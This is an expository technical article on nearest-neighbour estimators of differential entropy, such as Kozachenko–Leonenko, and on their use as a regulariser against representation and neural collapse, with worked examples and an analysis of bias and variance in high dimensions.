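# Nearest-neighbour estimators of differential entropy and their use as a regulariser against representation collapse

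## What is a collapsed representation, and what does entropy say about it?

Differential entropy measures how widely a continuous random variable spreads. For a cloud of points, it is high when the points scatter over a large volume and low when they bunch together. Nearest-neighbour estimators calculate it from a sample, using the distance from each point to the points closest to it. Kozachenko and Leonenko published the best-known version in 1987. Since 2018, researchers have also added a penalty for low entropy to the training objective of neural networks, to stop the vectors inside the network from bunching together, a failure called collapse. Whether the estimator is accurate and whether the penalty improves a network are largely separate questions.

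### Representations, losses and the unit sphere

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the input's representation or embedding at that layer, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. In ResNet18, a common image network, the layer just before the output produces 512 numbers, so every photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers often judge a network's representations by linear evaluation, in which they freeze the network, train a linear classifier on the representations, and measure the classifier's accuracy.

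Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a number, the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct label. Each adjustment uses a batch, a group of perhaps 128 or 256 examples, and not the whole dataset. A regulariser is an extra term that favours some further property of the solution. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, write the total as

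L_total = L_cls + α · L_reg,

where L_cls is the classification loss, L_reg is a term that falls as the representations spread out, and the weight α > 0 sets how much the spread counts against the classification.

Many methods also divide each representation z by its length, z̄ = z/‖z‖, before they compute such a term. Every vector then lies on the unit sphere, so only its direction matters. Harun and colleagues do this because a few very long vectors can distort the distances between pairs. A more basic reason follows from the scaling rule for entropy below.

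### Three kinds of collapse

In complete collapse, every input receives the same representation. The risk is greatest in self-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled data. A common method crops or recolours an image to make two distorted views of it, then trains the network to give both views the same representation. A network that maps every image to one fixed vector meets this goal perfectly, but its representations are useless because they don't distinguish one image from another.

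Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) deliberately caused collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using the agreement objective with no safeguard against collapse. A small extra network at the end, the projector, reduced each image to two numbers for plotting. All the points fell in the same place, and linear evaluation gave 28.56% accuracy.

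They then added a layer that rescales each of the two coordinates to unit variance within the batch. The points spread from a dot into a line, because the two coordinates now rose and fell together. This is dimensional collapse, in which the representations vary in only a few of the available directions. Accuracy rose to 69.52%. A layer that also removed the correlation between the coordinates let the points fill the plane and raised accuracy to 72.45%. With 128 outputs instead of two, the gap was larger, with accuracy at 70.85% for the correlated version and 84.41% for the decorrelated one. The decorrelated version did better at both sizes, but the added layers also change the course of training, so the whole gap can't be attributed to better use of the space.

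Contrastive methods do not escape this flattening, even though they also push the representations of different images apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained the contrastive method SimCLR on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional output vectors. A number of the matrix's singular values, which give the variance along each principal direction, had dropped to zero. They also derived two causes for simplified linear networks. The network's weights shrink where the distortions vary the input more than the data themselves do. In networks with more than one layer, the small singular values of the weights also grow in proportion to their own size, so they stay far behind the large ones.

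Whether dimensional collapse appears can depend on the layer. Jing and colleagues found it in the projector's output, but in the layer before the projector, which users keep after training, they found it only when they trained without a projector. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes dimensional collapse as redundancy among the coordinates and notes that its severity predicts performance on later tasks fairly well. On CIFAR-100, a probabilistic variant of SimCLR in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) had nearly twice as many dominant directions as ordinary SimCLR, which suggests that SimCLR still leaves much of its space empty.

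In class collapse, the representations of each class shrink towards their own point while the classes stay far apart. This occurs in supervised classifiers, including ones that classify very well, so it is much less obviously a fault than other forms of collapse.

### Neural collapse and its measure, NC1

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) give the standard account of class collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three families of image classifier on seven datasets, continuing long after the networks labelled nearly every training image correctly. In this late phase they found four regularities, which they named neural collapse. The variation within each class shrank (NC1). The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and as far apart in angle as possible, so that three classes form an equilateral triangle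 and four a regular tetrahedron (NC2). The weights of the final linear classifier aligned with those class means (NC3). As a result, the network came to pick the class with the nearest mean (NC4).

The label NC1 also serves for the number that tracks the first of these properties. Write z_{i,c} for the representation of the i-th example of class c, μ_c for the mean of class c, and μ_G for the mean of all representations. Two matrices then describe the spread:

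- Σ_W, the within-class covariance, is the average of (z_{i,c} − μ_c)(z_{i,c} − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples and classes.
- Σ_B, the between-class covariance, is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes.

With C the number of classes,

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C.

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ⁺ marks the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and returns zero in all others. Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse, because C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions and the space has many more. Papyan and colleagues interpret the result as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, where the noise is the scatter within classes and the signal is the distance between them. A lower value means stronger collapse.

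If two classes in the plane are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with standard deviation σ in both directions, then Σ_B has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, and NC1 = σ²/2. Shrinking σ from 1 to 0.01 reduces NC1 from 0.5 to 0.00005. A class could spread out vertically without raising NC1, because the class means differ only horizontally. Doubling every vector also leaves NC1 unchanged, because it multiplies Σ_W by four and Σ_B⁺ by a quarter.

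Researchers disagree about how much class collapse matters for performance. Papyan and colleagues credited it with better generalisation, and their networks' test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between reaching near-zero training error and the end of training. On ImageNet, however, two of the three networks lost accuracy, one of them falling from 65.04% to 62.38%. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 shows the collapse on training images, but finds that it does not on test images. A low NC1 on the training set is therefore weak evidence about how a network treats new examples.

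### Differential entropy

Let X be a random vector with d coordinates and probability density p. Its differential entropy is

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

or minus the average log-density. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Where points crowd together the density is high and h is low.

The ordinary entropy of a discrete variable, such as a die roll, measures information absolutely and is never negative. Differential entropy is relative and can be negative. If one divides the range of a continuous variable into narrow bins of width Δ, the ordinary entropy of the bin number is about h − log Δ, where h is the variable's differential entropy. This sum grows without limit as the bins narrow. Because h leaves out the bin-width term, it only allows comparisons between variables at the same resolution. *Lecture 15*, from an MIT course on information theory, quotes Claude Shannon, the field's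 founder, as saying that in the continuous case the measurement is "relative to the coordinate system". A variable spread evenly over an interval of length a has density 1/a and differential entropy log a, which is zero for length one and about −2.3 nats for length 0.1.

For a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with covariance matrix Σ, the integral has a closed form:

h = ½ log((2πe)^d det Σ).

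The determinant det Σ is the product of the variances along the principal axes. If even one of those variances approaches zero, so does the product, and h heads towards minus infinity however wide the other axes are. Entropy thus registers dimensional collapse as well as complete collapse, where every variance vanishes at once. (If the points lie exactly on a line or sheet they have no density in the full space, and h is not properly defined there at all.)

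If the representations of a single class form a two-dimensional Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in both directions, their entropy is log(2πeσ²), or about 2.84 nats at σ = 1. Shrinking the class to σ = 0.01 lowers the entropy to about −6.37 nats, a loss of 2 · log 100 ≈ 9.2 nats. Each direction contributes log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so the same shrinkage in 512 dimensions would lower the entropy by about 2,360 nats.

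The reverse operation exposes a loophole. Multiplying every vector by a factor a > 0 spreads the same probability over a volume a^d times as large, so the density at each point falls by that factor and

h(aX) = h(X) + d · log a.

Doubling all the vectors in a 512-dimensional layer therefore raises the entropy by about 355 nats without changing the arrangement of the points. The shrunken class could recover its 9.2 nats if the network made every vector a hundred times longer, and NC1 would not change. Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, constrain the scale of the representations because entropy can otherwise rise "without enriching the representation".

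Once the scale is fixed, entropy has a definite maximum, and the constraint determines which distribution attains it. If the mean is zero and the total variance (the sum of the variances of all coordinates) is fixed, the maximiser is the isotropic Gaussian, which spreads equally in every direction. If every vector must have length one, it is the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. Kappiyath and colleagues derive both from one identity. Let p* be the proposed maximiser and p any other density that obeys the constraint. Then

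h(p) = h(p*) − KL(p ‖ p*),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from p* and is zero only when the two coincide. The identity holds because log p* depends on x only through quantities that the constraint has already fixed: the squared length in the Gaussian case, nothing at all in the uniform one.

Density on the sphere has to be measured per unit of surface area, because a surface has no volume. The maximum entropy is then the logarithm of the area, which is log 2π ≈ 1.84 nats for a circle. The area of a unit sphere becomes very small in high dimensions, and for 512 coordinates the maximum is about −868 nats. A large negative entropy is therefore not in itself a sign of collapse. An entropy value is meaningful only when compared with another from the same space at the same scale.

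Fixing the total variance closes the loophole but does not by itself prevent class collapse. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) gives the counterexample of a variable concentrated in two narrow spikes at +a and −a. If a = 1 and each spike has half the probability and a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance is almost exactly 1, the same as for a standard Gaussian, but the entropy is about −2.49 nats, compared with the Gaussian's 1.42. With one class per spike, this is a simple case of class collapse that a variance check would miss. In general, h ≤ ½ log(2πe · Var), so small variance forces low entropy, but large variance does not guarantee high entropy.

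Clapham and colleagues also found that entropy, like variance, can be low for a part of a representation that still carries information about the input. They studied variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. Some of those numbers often collapse to near-constants. Across 180 trained models, entropy and a standard variance threshold gave different results for which numbers had collapsed in fewer than 1% of cases. Yet when the researchers corrected for the tiny scale of the collapsed numbers, they could still decode properties of the input from them, including the class label.

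## How can the distance to a nearest neighbour measure entropy?

Differential entropy is the average of −log p(x), where p is the density. If p were known at each of N sampled points, the sample mean −(1/N) Σ log p(X_i) would approximate the entropy. *Efficient Multivariate Entropy Estimation via k-Nearest Neighbour Distances* (Berrett, Samworth and Yuan, 2016) calls this mean the "oracle" estimator. For the representations inside a network, p is unknown, and a researcher has only a sample of N vectors, one for each input. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator therefore replaces log p(X_i) with an estimate based on the distance from X_i to a neighbour. This is possible because points with close neighbours usually lie where the density is high.

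### From a distance to a density

Take one sample x and draw a ball around it that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, at distance ρ. In one dimension the ball is the interval from x − ρ to x + ρ, and in two it is a disc. In d dimensions its volume is V_d ρ^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius one:

V_d = π^{d/2} / Γ(1 + d/2).

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers between the integers, and Γ(n) = (n − 1)! when n is a positive whole number. The formula gives V_1 = 2, V_2 = π and V_3 = 4π/3. The volume peaks at about 5.26 for d = 5 and then shrinks quickly, with log V_d at about −874 for d = 512.

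Let q be the probability inside the ball, meaning the chance that a fresh draw from p would land there. If the density hardly changes across the ball, then

q ≈ p(x) · V_d · ρ^d.

A computer can measure ρ and calculate V_d, so p(x) would follow at once from q. Unfortunately q depends on p too.

The ball reaches k of the other points, so its probability mass q is roughly k/N. Dividing k/N by the ball's volume gives the density estimate k/(N V_d ρ^d), which Singh and Póczos (2016), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators*, trace to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry in 1965. The estimate converges to the true density if k grows without limit while k/N shrinks to zero. With k = 1 it varies widely from point to point however large the sample. For about one point in twenty, q is so far below 1/N that the estimate is nearly twenty times the true density or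 more. For another one in twenty, q exceeds 3/N and the estimate is less than a third of the true density.

### The probability inside the ball

The estimator gets round this because the distribution of q does not depend on p, which Singh and Póczos (2016) call its motivating insight in *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation*. Let u_j be the probability inside a ball centred on x that extends just far enough to reach another sample X_j. X_j has a 30% chance of lying within the ball around x that contains 30% of the probability, so u_j has a 30% chance of being below 0.3. The same holds for any other percentage, so u_j is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of p. The other N − 1 samples give N − 1 such numbers, and q is the k-th smallest.

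Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004), reach the same result by counting. One of the N − 1 other points must lie on the edge of the ball, k − 1 must lie inside it and N − k − 1 outside. The density of q is then

k · C(N − 1, k) · q^{k−1} · (1 − q)^{N−k−1},

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from N − 1. This is the Beta(k, N − k) distribution. Its mean is k/N, so the obvious guess was right on average.

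Entropy, however, needs the average of log q, which is lower than the log of the average because occasional tiny values of q have very negative logs. The exact figure comes from the integral

∫₀¹ q^{a−1} (1 − q)^{b−1} dq = Γ(a) Γ(b) / Γ(a + b).

Differentiating the left side with respect to a puts a factor log q inside the integral. Dividing by the original integral turns this into the average of log q under the Beta(a, b) distribution. On the right side, the same two operations give the derivative of the logarithm, which is ψ(a) − ψ(a + b), where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of log Γ. With a = k and b = N − k,

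E[log q] = ψ(k) − ψ(N).

At whole numbers the digamma function is easy to compute. It starts at ψ(1) = −γ, where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant, and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves a sum of fractions:

ψ(N) − ψ(k) = 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1).

For example, with two samples and k = 1, there is only one other point, so q is uniform between 0 and 1. The average log of such a number is −1, which matches the formula.

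For large n, ψ(n) is close to log n − 1/(2n), so at k = 1 the average of log q approaches −log N − γ as N grows, where γ is Euler's constant. Guessing q = 1/N therefore overstates log q by about 0.58 nats on average. *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko Entropy Estimator* (Delattre and Fournier, 2016) gives a quick version of the argument for this case. When N is large, N·q is approximately exponential with mean one, and the average log of an exponential variable with that mean is exactly −γ.

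### The estimator

Taking logs of q ≈ p(x) V_d ρ^d gives log p(x) ≈ log q − log V_d − d log ρ. Putting the known average ψ(k) − ψ(N) in place of log q, reversing the sign and averaging over all N samples produces the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator:

Ĥ = (d/N) Σ log ρ_i + log V_d + ψ(N) − ψ(k).

Here ρ_i is the distance from X_i to its k-th nearest neighbour. Only the sum depends on the data. Multiplying every vector by a > 0 multiplies every distance by a and adds d log a to Ĥ, and the true entropy changes by the same amount.

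Replacing log q with its average causes an error at every point. With k = 1 and a large sample, this error has a standard deviation of π/√6, or about 1.28 nats, so no single log-density is trustworthy. Across the whole sample the errors largely cancel. If 256 of them were independent, their mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 nats. (They are not quite independent, since two points that are each other's nearest neighbour share one distance.)

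Because of this cancellation, the method needs no global model of the density. Many other methods first fit p everywhere, with a histogram or a smoothing kernel, and then compute the entropy of the fit. In a 512-dimensional space, a histogram with ten bins per coordinate has 10^512 cells. The neighbour method needs one rough local estimate per sample and a correction that depends only on k and N. *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate* (2021) proves that the estimate can converge to the true entropy without any smoothness condition on the density.

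The remaining approximation is that the density is constant within each ball. Kraskov and colleagues point out that the estimator would be exactly right on average if this were true. Singh and Póczos show that, in general, its average is the value obtained by replacing p(x) with the mean density over the ball around x. The balls are smaller where samples are denser, so the amount of smoothing adapts to the data. This smoothing introduces a bias that depends heavily on the dimension.

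### Five points on a line

Suppose a sample consists of the points 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, from the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, whose true entropy is 0. With k = 1 the calculation starts from these distances:

| Point | Nearest neighbour | ρ | log ρ | Interval of radius ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −1.897 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −1.897 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
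| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.204 | 0.60 to 1.20 |

The mean of log ρ is −1.921. The dimension is one, so log V_1 = log 2 ≈ 0.693, and ψ(5) − ψ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.083. The total is about 0.86 nats, which is above the maximum entropy on this interval, the uniform distribution's 0.

Part of the error arises because the intervals around 0.1 and 0.9 extend beyond 0 and 1, where the density is zero, so the formula overestimates the space around those points. *Entropy Estimation via Uniformization* (Ao and Li, 2023) cuts each ball off at the boundary and proves that the trimmed estimator is exactly unbiased for a uniform distribution. Trimming shortens the first interval from 0.30 to 0.25 and the last from 0.60 to 0.40, which lowers the estimate to about 0.74. The method requires knowing where the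 boundary is, which is rarely known for a network's representations.

The remaining 0.74 is due to chance. These five points are unusually evenly spread, so the average log-probability of their trimmed intervals is −1.35. Five random points would give −2.08 on average, because random samples often contain two points that are very close together. Errors of half a nat or more are common with a sample this small.

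### Why papers print different constants

Published versions of the estimator differ, mostly in harmless ways. Berrett and colleagues use log(N − 1) where the formula above has ψ(N), as do Delattre and Fournier, who write it as log N because their sample has N + 1 points. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) uses log N for a sample of N. The value of ψ(N) lies between the two logarithms. For the five points, log(N − 1) gives 0.74, which matches the trimmed figure only by coincidence, and log N gives 0.96. With 256 samples, each logarithmic version differs from the digamma version by about 0.002 nats. At k = 1 the term −ψ(k) is γ, so some papers print Euler's constant and no digamma function.

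The volume constant in the estimator has to match the definition of distance. Kraskov and colleagues let ε stand for twice the distance ρ to the neighbour, and their constant c_d is the volume of a ball of diameter one. Their c_d ε^d therefore equals V_d ρ^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius one. Combining c_d with ρ instead of ε lowers the entropy estimate by d log 2 nats, the same change as halving every vector.

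V_d also depends on the choice of distance. Under the maximum norm, which takes the largest difference in any one coordinate, the "ball" is a cube with side 2ρ, so V_d = 2^d. The surface of the unit sphere in d coordinates has only d − 1 dimensions, so for vectors on it, d − 1 replaces d in the general setting of Singh and Póczos.

Harun and colleagues print an estimate for network layers of any width:

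(1/N) Σ log(N · ρ_i) + ln 2 + γ.

The printed expression is the one-dimensional formula, with V_1 = 2 and no factor d in front of the logarithm, so it does not estimate the entropy of a 512-dimensional layer. For such a layer, the constant should be ln V_512 ≈ −874 instead of ln 2, and the log distances should be multiplied by 512. The error does not affect training, because the loss omits the additive constants and the weight α can absorb a fixed factor.

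### Choosing k

Kozachenko and Leonenko used only the nearest neighbour, k = 1. This makes the balls as small as the sample allows, so the assumption of constant density within each ball is most plausible. A larger k makes the distances vary less, because each depends on more points, but it widens the balls and so increases the bias. For the five points, k = 2 gives an estimate of 0.61 nats.

Gao and colleagues report that k is typically between 4 and 8 in practice, and they stress that the correction term is crucial at such small values. Without it, the formula would contain log k instead of ψ(k), and the estimate would be too low by 0.58 nats at k = 1, 0.13 at k = 4 and 0.06 at k = 8.

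Berrett and colleagues take a weighted average of the estimates for several values of k, choosing the weights so that the largest bias terms cancel. Their theory allows k to be about (log N)^6, which is meaningful only for very large samples. For a thousand points it is over 100,000, and it stays above the sample size until N reaches about 24 million.

The estimator also fails when points repeat, because at k = 1 two identical vectors give ρ = 0, which makes log ρ, and so the whole estimate, minus infinity. A continuous density produces exact ties with probability zero, but rounded measurements and duplicate records often produce them. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, note that the logarithm impairs the estimator on data that mix continuous and discrete values, where ties are routine. Choosing k larger than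 the number of copies of any point avoids the infinity.

### Finding the neighbours

Almost all the computing time goes into the search for neighbours. The plain method measures the distance between every pair of points, which takes time proportional to d·N² for N points with d coordinates. A batch of 256 vectors with 512 coordinates has 32,640 pairs, so there are about 17 million coordinate differences to square. This is a small job for modern hardware, since ResNet18 needs well over a billion multiplications to process one photograph of the usual size.

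Finding every point's nearest neighbour by comparing all pairs takes on the order of d · N² operations for N points in d dimensions, or about 3 × 10¹² for a million points in three dimensions. A k-d tree reduces this by repeatedly splitting the space along one coordinate at a time, so that a search can skip regions too far away to contain the nearest point. Singh and Póczos give its running time as on the order of 2^d · N log N for small d, which is roughly 1.6 × 10⁸ operations in the same example.

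The factor 2^d rules the tree out for wide network layers. Even with a million points, these two formulas cross at around 20 dimensions, beyond which comparing all pairs is cheaper. (Both leave out constant factors, so the crossing point is only a rough guide.)

### From gaps on a line to balls in any dimension

A simpler method already existed for one dimension, based on the gaps between neighbouring values in the sorted sample, which are smaller where the sample is dense. Madukaife and Phuc (2024), in *Estimation of Shannon differential entropy*, review 45 entropy estimators and describe Vasicek's, from 1976, as one of the earliest. For each point in a sample of N, Vasicek's estimator uses the distance between the m-th value below and the m-th value above, an interval that should contain about 2m/N of the probability.

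In 1992 van Es published a version with a correction much like Kozachenko and Leonenko's. When it uses only the gaps between consecutive values, it adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N to the mean log gap. The five points have gaps of 0.15, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.30, which gives an estimate of 0.59 nats. This is closer to zero than 0.86, partly because no gap extends past the ends of the interval. Kraskov and colleagues print a nearly identical formula with the signs of the digamma terms reversed, evidently by mistake. As printed, their formula gives −3.78 for the same points.

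Points have no natural order in two or more dimensions, so gaps have no counterpart there. The nearest-neighbour method needs only a distance, so it works unchanged in any number of dimensions. Madukaife and Phuc ran simulations with 27 of the estimators, using samples of 10, 50 and 100 points in up to five dimensions. Gap-based estimators generally did best in one dimension, and nearest-neighbour estimators were generally the weakest of the three families.

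Kozachenko and Leonenko (1987), in *Sample Estimate of the Entropy of a Random Vector*, gave conditions under which their nearest-neighbour estimator becomes unbiased and converges to the true entropy as the sample grows. According to Berrett and colleagues, a 2003 paper extended the case for the estimator to the kth nearest neighbour, for any fixed k, but only by heuristic argument.

In 2004 Kraskov and colleagues used the estimator to measure mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. It equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), so three separate entropy estimates would do. But for the same k, neighbours are farther apart in the joint space of X and Y than in either space alone. The three biases therefore differ in size and do not cancel. Kraskov and colleagues instead find the distance to the k-th neighbour in the joint space, count how many points lie within that distance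 in X alone and in Y alone, and use those counts to set k for the two single-variable estimates. The distances then drop out of the formula entirely, which leaves

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩,

where n_x and n_y are the two counts and the angle brackets mean an average over all points. In their simulations the result was zero, up to statistical noise, whenever the variables were independent. They had no proof of this. The method became very popular anyway, and Gao and colleagues proved in 2016 that it converges to the true mutual information.

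## How wrong is the estimate, and why does dimension make it worse?

An estimate's error comes from bias, the gap between its average over many samples and the true value, and variance, the scatter of single estimates around that average. The variance of the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator stays modest, but its bias can become very large in high dimensions.

A standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions has a true entropy of about 726 nats. In a sample of 512 points, a typical point lies 22.6 from the centre of the cloud and about 29.4 from its nearest neighbour. With k = 1, these distances give an estimate of roughly 860 nats, about 135 too high. The oracle estimator, which uses the true density, would typically miss by 0.7 nats. The ball around each point reaches past the centre of the cloud, but most of its volume is empty space outside the cloud. The formula divides by the whole volume, so the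 density comes out too low and the entropy too high.

### Where the bias comes from

The estimator assumes a constant density inside every ball. A straight slope breaks this assumption but does no harm, because the extra density on one side of the point makes up for the missing density on the other. Curvature does cause an error. For a small ball of radius ρ around x, the mean density is approximately

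p(x) + ρ² · Δp(x) / (2(d + 2)),

where Δp, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of p along the d coordinates. Near the peak of a bell curve Δp is negative, so the mean density is lower than p(x) and the estimate of −log p(x) is too high. In the tails the density curves upwards and the estimate is too low. The two errors only partly cancel.

Edges cause a second error, as the points 0.1 and 0.9 showed in the five-point example. Berrett and colleagues calculated the exact bias for the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. With the ψ(N) version of the formula, it is (k/N)(log 4 − 1), or about 0.39 · k/N. At k = 1, that is 0.08 nats for five points and 0.0015 for 256. In many dimensions, however, almost all the volume is near an edge. Only 2% of the interval lies within 0.01 of an end, compared with 99.997% of a 512-dimensional unit cube that lies within 0.01 of a face.

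Singh and Póczos point out that a published proof of a faster rate on the interval overlooked this edge error. Their own bound assumes the density falls to zero at the edge. A closed surface such as a circle or sphere has no edge, so unit vectors avoid this error if the formula uses the distances, areas and dimension of the sphere.

The tails of the distribution add to the bias because samples are sparse there. The nearest neighbour is then far away, and the density can change many times over between the two points. Berrett and colleagues exclude the worst cases by requiring that the average of ‖X‖^α be finite for some α. Their bound on the bias contains a term of about (k/N)^{α/(α+d)}, so the guarantee is weaker when α is small. With α = 10 and d = 512, the exponent is only 0.02.

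The estimate is most visibly wrong when coordinates are strongly correlated. Suppose that 1,000 points are drawn uniformly at random from a strip of length 1 and width w, so the true entropy is log w. If w is much smaller than the typical gap of 0.001 between points, the distance to the nearest neighbour depends only on the positions along the strip. The two-dimensional formula then gives about −7.7 nats whatever the width, but the true entropy is −13.8 for w = 10⁻⁶ and −27.6 for w = 10⁻¹². The estimate is too high because the formula counts the whole area of the disc that reaches from each point to its nearest neighbour, and almost all of that disc lies outside the strip. The same problem arises when data lie close to a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, as a network's representations often do.

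Lombardi and Pant (2015), in *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator*, tested this case with up to ten coordinates. One coordinate was a Gaussian variable x, and the others were multiples of x plus noise. With 5,000 samples and k = 4, the plain estimate became less accurate as they added coordinates. The error was larger when the noise was small, because less noise makes the coordinates more strongly correlated.

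### The rate and the threshold at four dimensions

Since p(x) · V_d · ρ^d ≈ k/N, the squared radius ρ² is proportional to (k/N)^{2/d}, and the curvature error above shrinks at the same rate. Berrett and colleagues derive the constant as well. For d ≥ 3, and for densities that are smooth enough and have light enough tails, the leading term of the bias is

− [Γ(k + 2/d) / Γ(k)] · N^{−2/d} / (2(d + 2) V_d^{2/d}) · ∫ Δp(x) / p(x)^{2/d} dx.

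The ratio of gamma functions is close to k^{2/d}, which gives the order (k/N)^{2/d}.

Random scatter shrinks like N^{−1/2}. The bias shrinks faster only if 2/d exceeds 1/2, so only in one, two or three dimensions. In those dimensions, if k grows slowly with N, the plain estimator is efficient, meaning that no method has a smaller error in large samples. Berrett and colleagues show that the bias generally prevents this in four or more dimensions. The exception is a density for which the integral is zero.

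| Dimension d | N^(−2/d) at N = 512 | Increase in N that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.016 | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 0.044 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 32 times |
| 50 | 0.78 | 34 million times |
| 512 | 0.98 | 10⁷⁷ times |

With 512 coordinates, the factor falls to one half only at 2^256 samples. This is because neighbours in 512 dimensions are hardly nearer than any other points. For example, a ball with 1/512 of the volume of a unit ball has a radius of 0.988.

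These figures illustrate a rate but do not predict the error. For the 512-dimensional Gaussian above, the leading term is about −1 nat, while the actual error is about +135 nats. The formula holds only when the balls are small, and no feasible sample makes them small in 512 dimensions.

Singh and Póczos prove a bound that holds at finite sample sizes:

|bias| ≤ C · (k/N)^{β/D}.

Here β, at most 2, measures how smooth the density is, and D is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. D can be far below the number of coordinates, which is the main reason to hope the estimator will work on a network's representations. The constant C depends on the unknown density, so a user cannot work out from the bound how large the error is in a particular case.

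### Variance and convergence

N times the variance approaches the variance of log p(X), which even the oracle estimator incurs, plus an extra amount that depends only on k, d and the choice of distance. Berrett and colleagues calculate this extra amount for fixed k:

| Dimension d | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

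For a Gaussian, the variance of log p(X) is d/2. In ten dimensions the total variance is therefore 7.85 at k = 1 and 5.40 at k = 5, against 5 for the oracle, so the standard deviations are about 25% and 4% larger than the oracle's. Delattre and Fournier computed the excess over d/2 at k = 1 for the maximum norm in up to 20 dimensions, where it levels off near 3. In high dimensions this excess is small compared with d/2.

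Singh and Póczos prove that the estimator's variance shrinks like 1/N. Removing one sample changes the nearest-neighbour distance only for points that had it among their neighbours, and geometry limits how many points can share a neighbour. That limit grows with the kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, which is 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24. In high dimensions, the actual variance is therefore much smaller than their bound.

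An estimate with low variance can still be far from the true entropy. Berrett and colleagues, like Delattre and Fournier, construct confidence intervals from the scatter of the log distances, and these intervals are valid only when the bias is negligible. In the example with 512 coordinates, such an interval would extend about 1.4 nats either side of an estimate that is 135 nats too high. Repeating the experiment on fresh samples would give nearly the same estimate.

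With unlimited data, the estimator converges under very weak conditions. *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate* proves that, when the true entropy is finite, the average size of the error goes to zero if and only if the average of log(‖X‖ + 1) is finite. Even the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean because its tails are so heavy, meets this condition. The paper also gives an example that fails it, a variable spread evenly over infinitely many short intervals. The j-th interval has length 1/(j(j + 1)) and starts at 2^(2^j), so the first four start at 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The lengths add up to one, so the true entropy is 0, but the estimate grows without limit. Bounded data always meet the condition, but meeting it does not guarantee any particular speed of convergence.

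### One point, the choice of k, and dependent samples

A single point can also change the estimate sharply. The five points of the previous section, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, gave 0.86 nats at k = 1. The table shows how the estimate changes when one of them moves.

| Sample | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original five points | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 moved to 0.101 | −1.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 moved to 90 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

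Moving the point at 0.25 next to the one at 0.1 leaves the two only 0.001 apart. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, so this distance enters the sum twice and the estimate drops by 2 nats. Every further tenfold reduction of the gap lowers it by another 0.92 nats, without limit. At k = 2 the estimate does not use the gap within the pair and hardly changes. A larger k gives no such protection against an outlier, because all its neighbours are far away. However, making the outlier's neighbour distance 298 times longer adds only 1.14 nats, because the estimate uses the logarithm of the distance.

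Dimension magnifies both effects because the estimate multiplies each log distance by d/N. With 256 points in 512 dimensions, the estimate falls by 9.2 nats if two mutual nearest neighbours move ten times closer together, and rises by 4.6 nats if one outlier moves ten times farther from its nearest neighbour.

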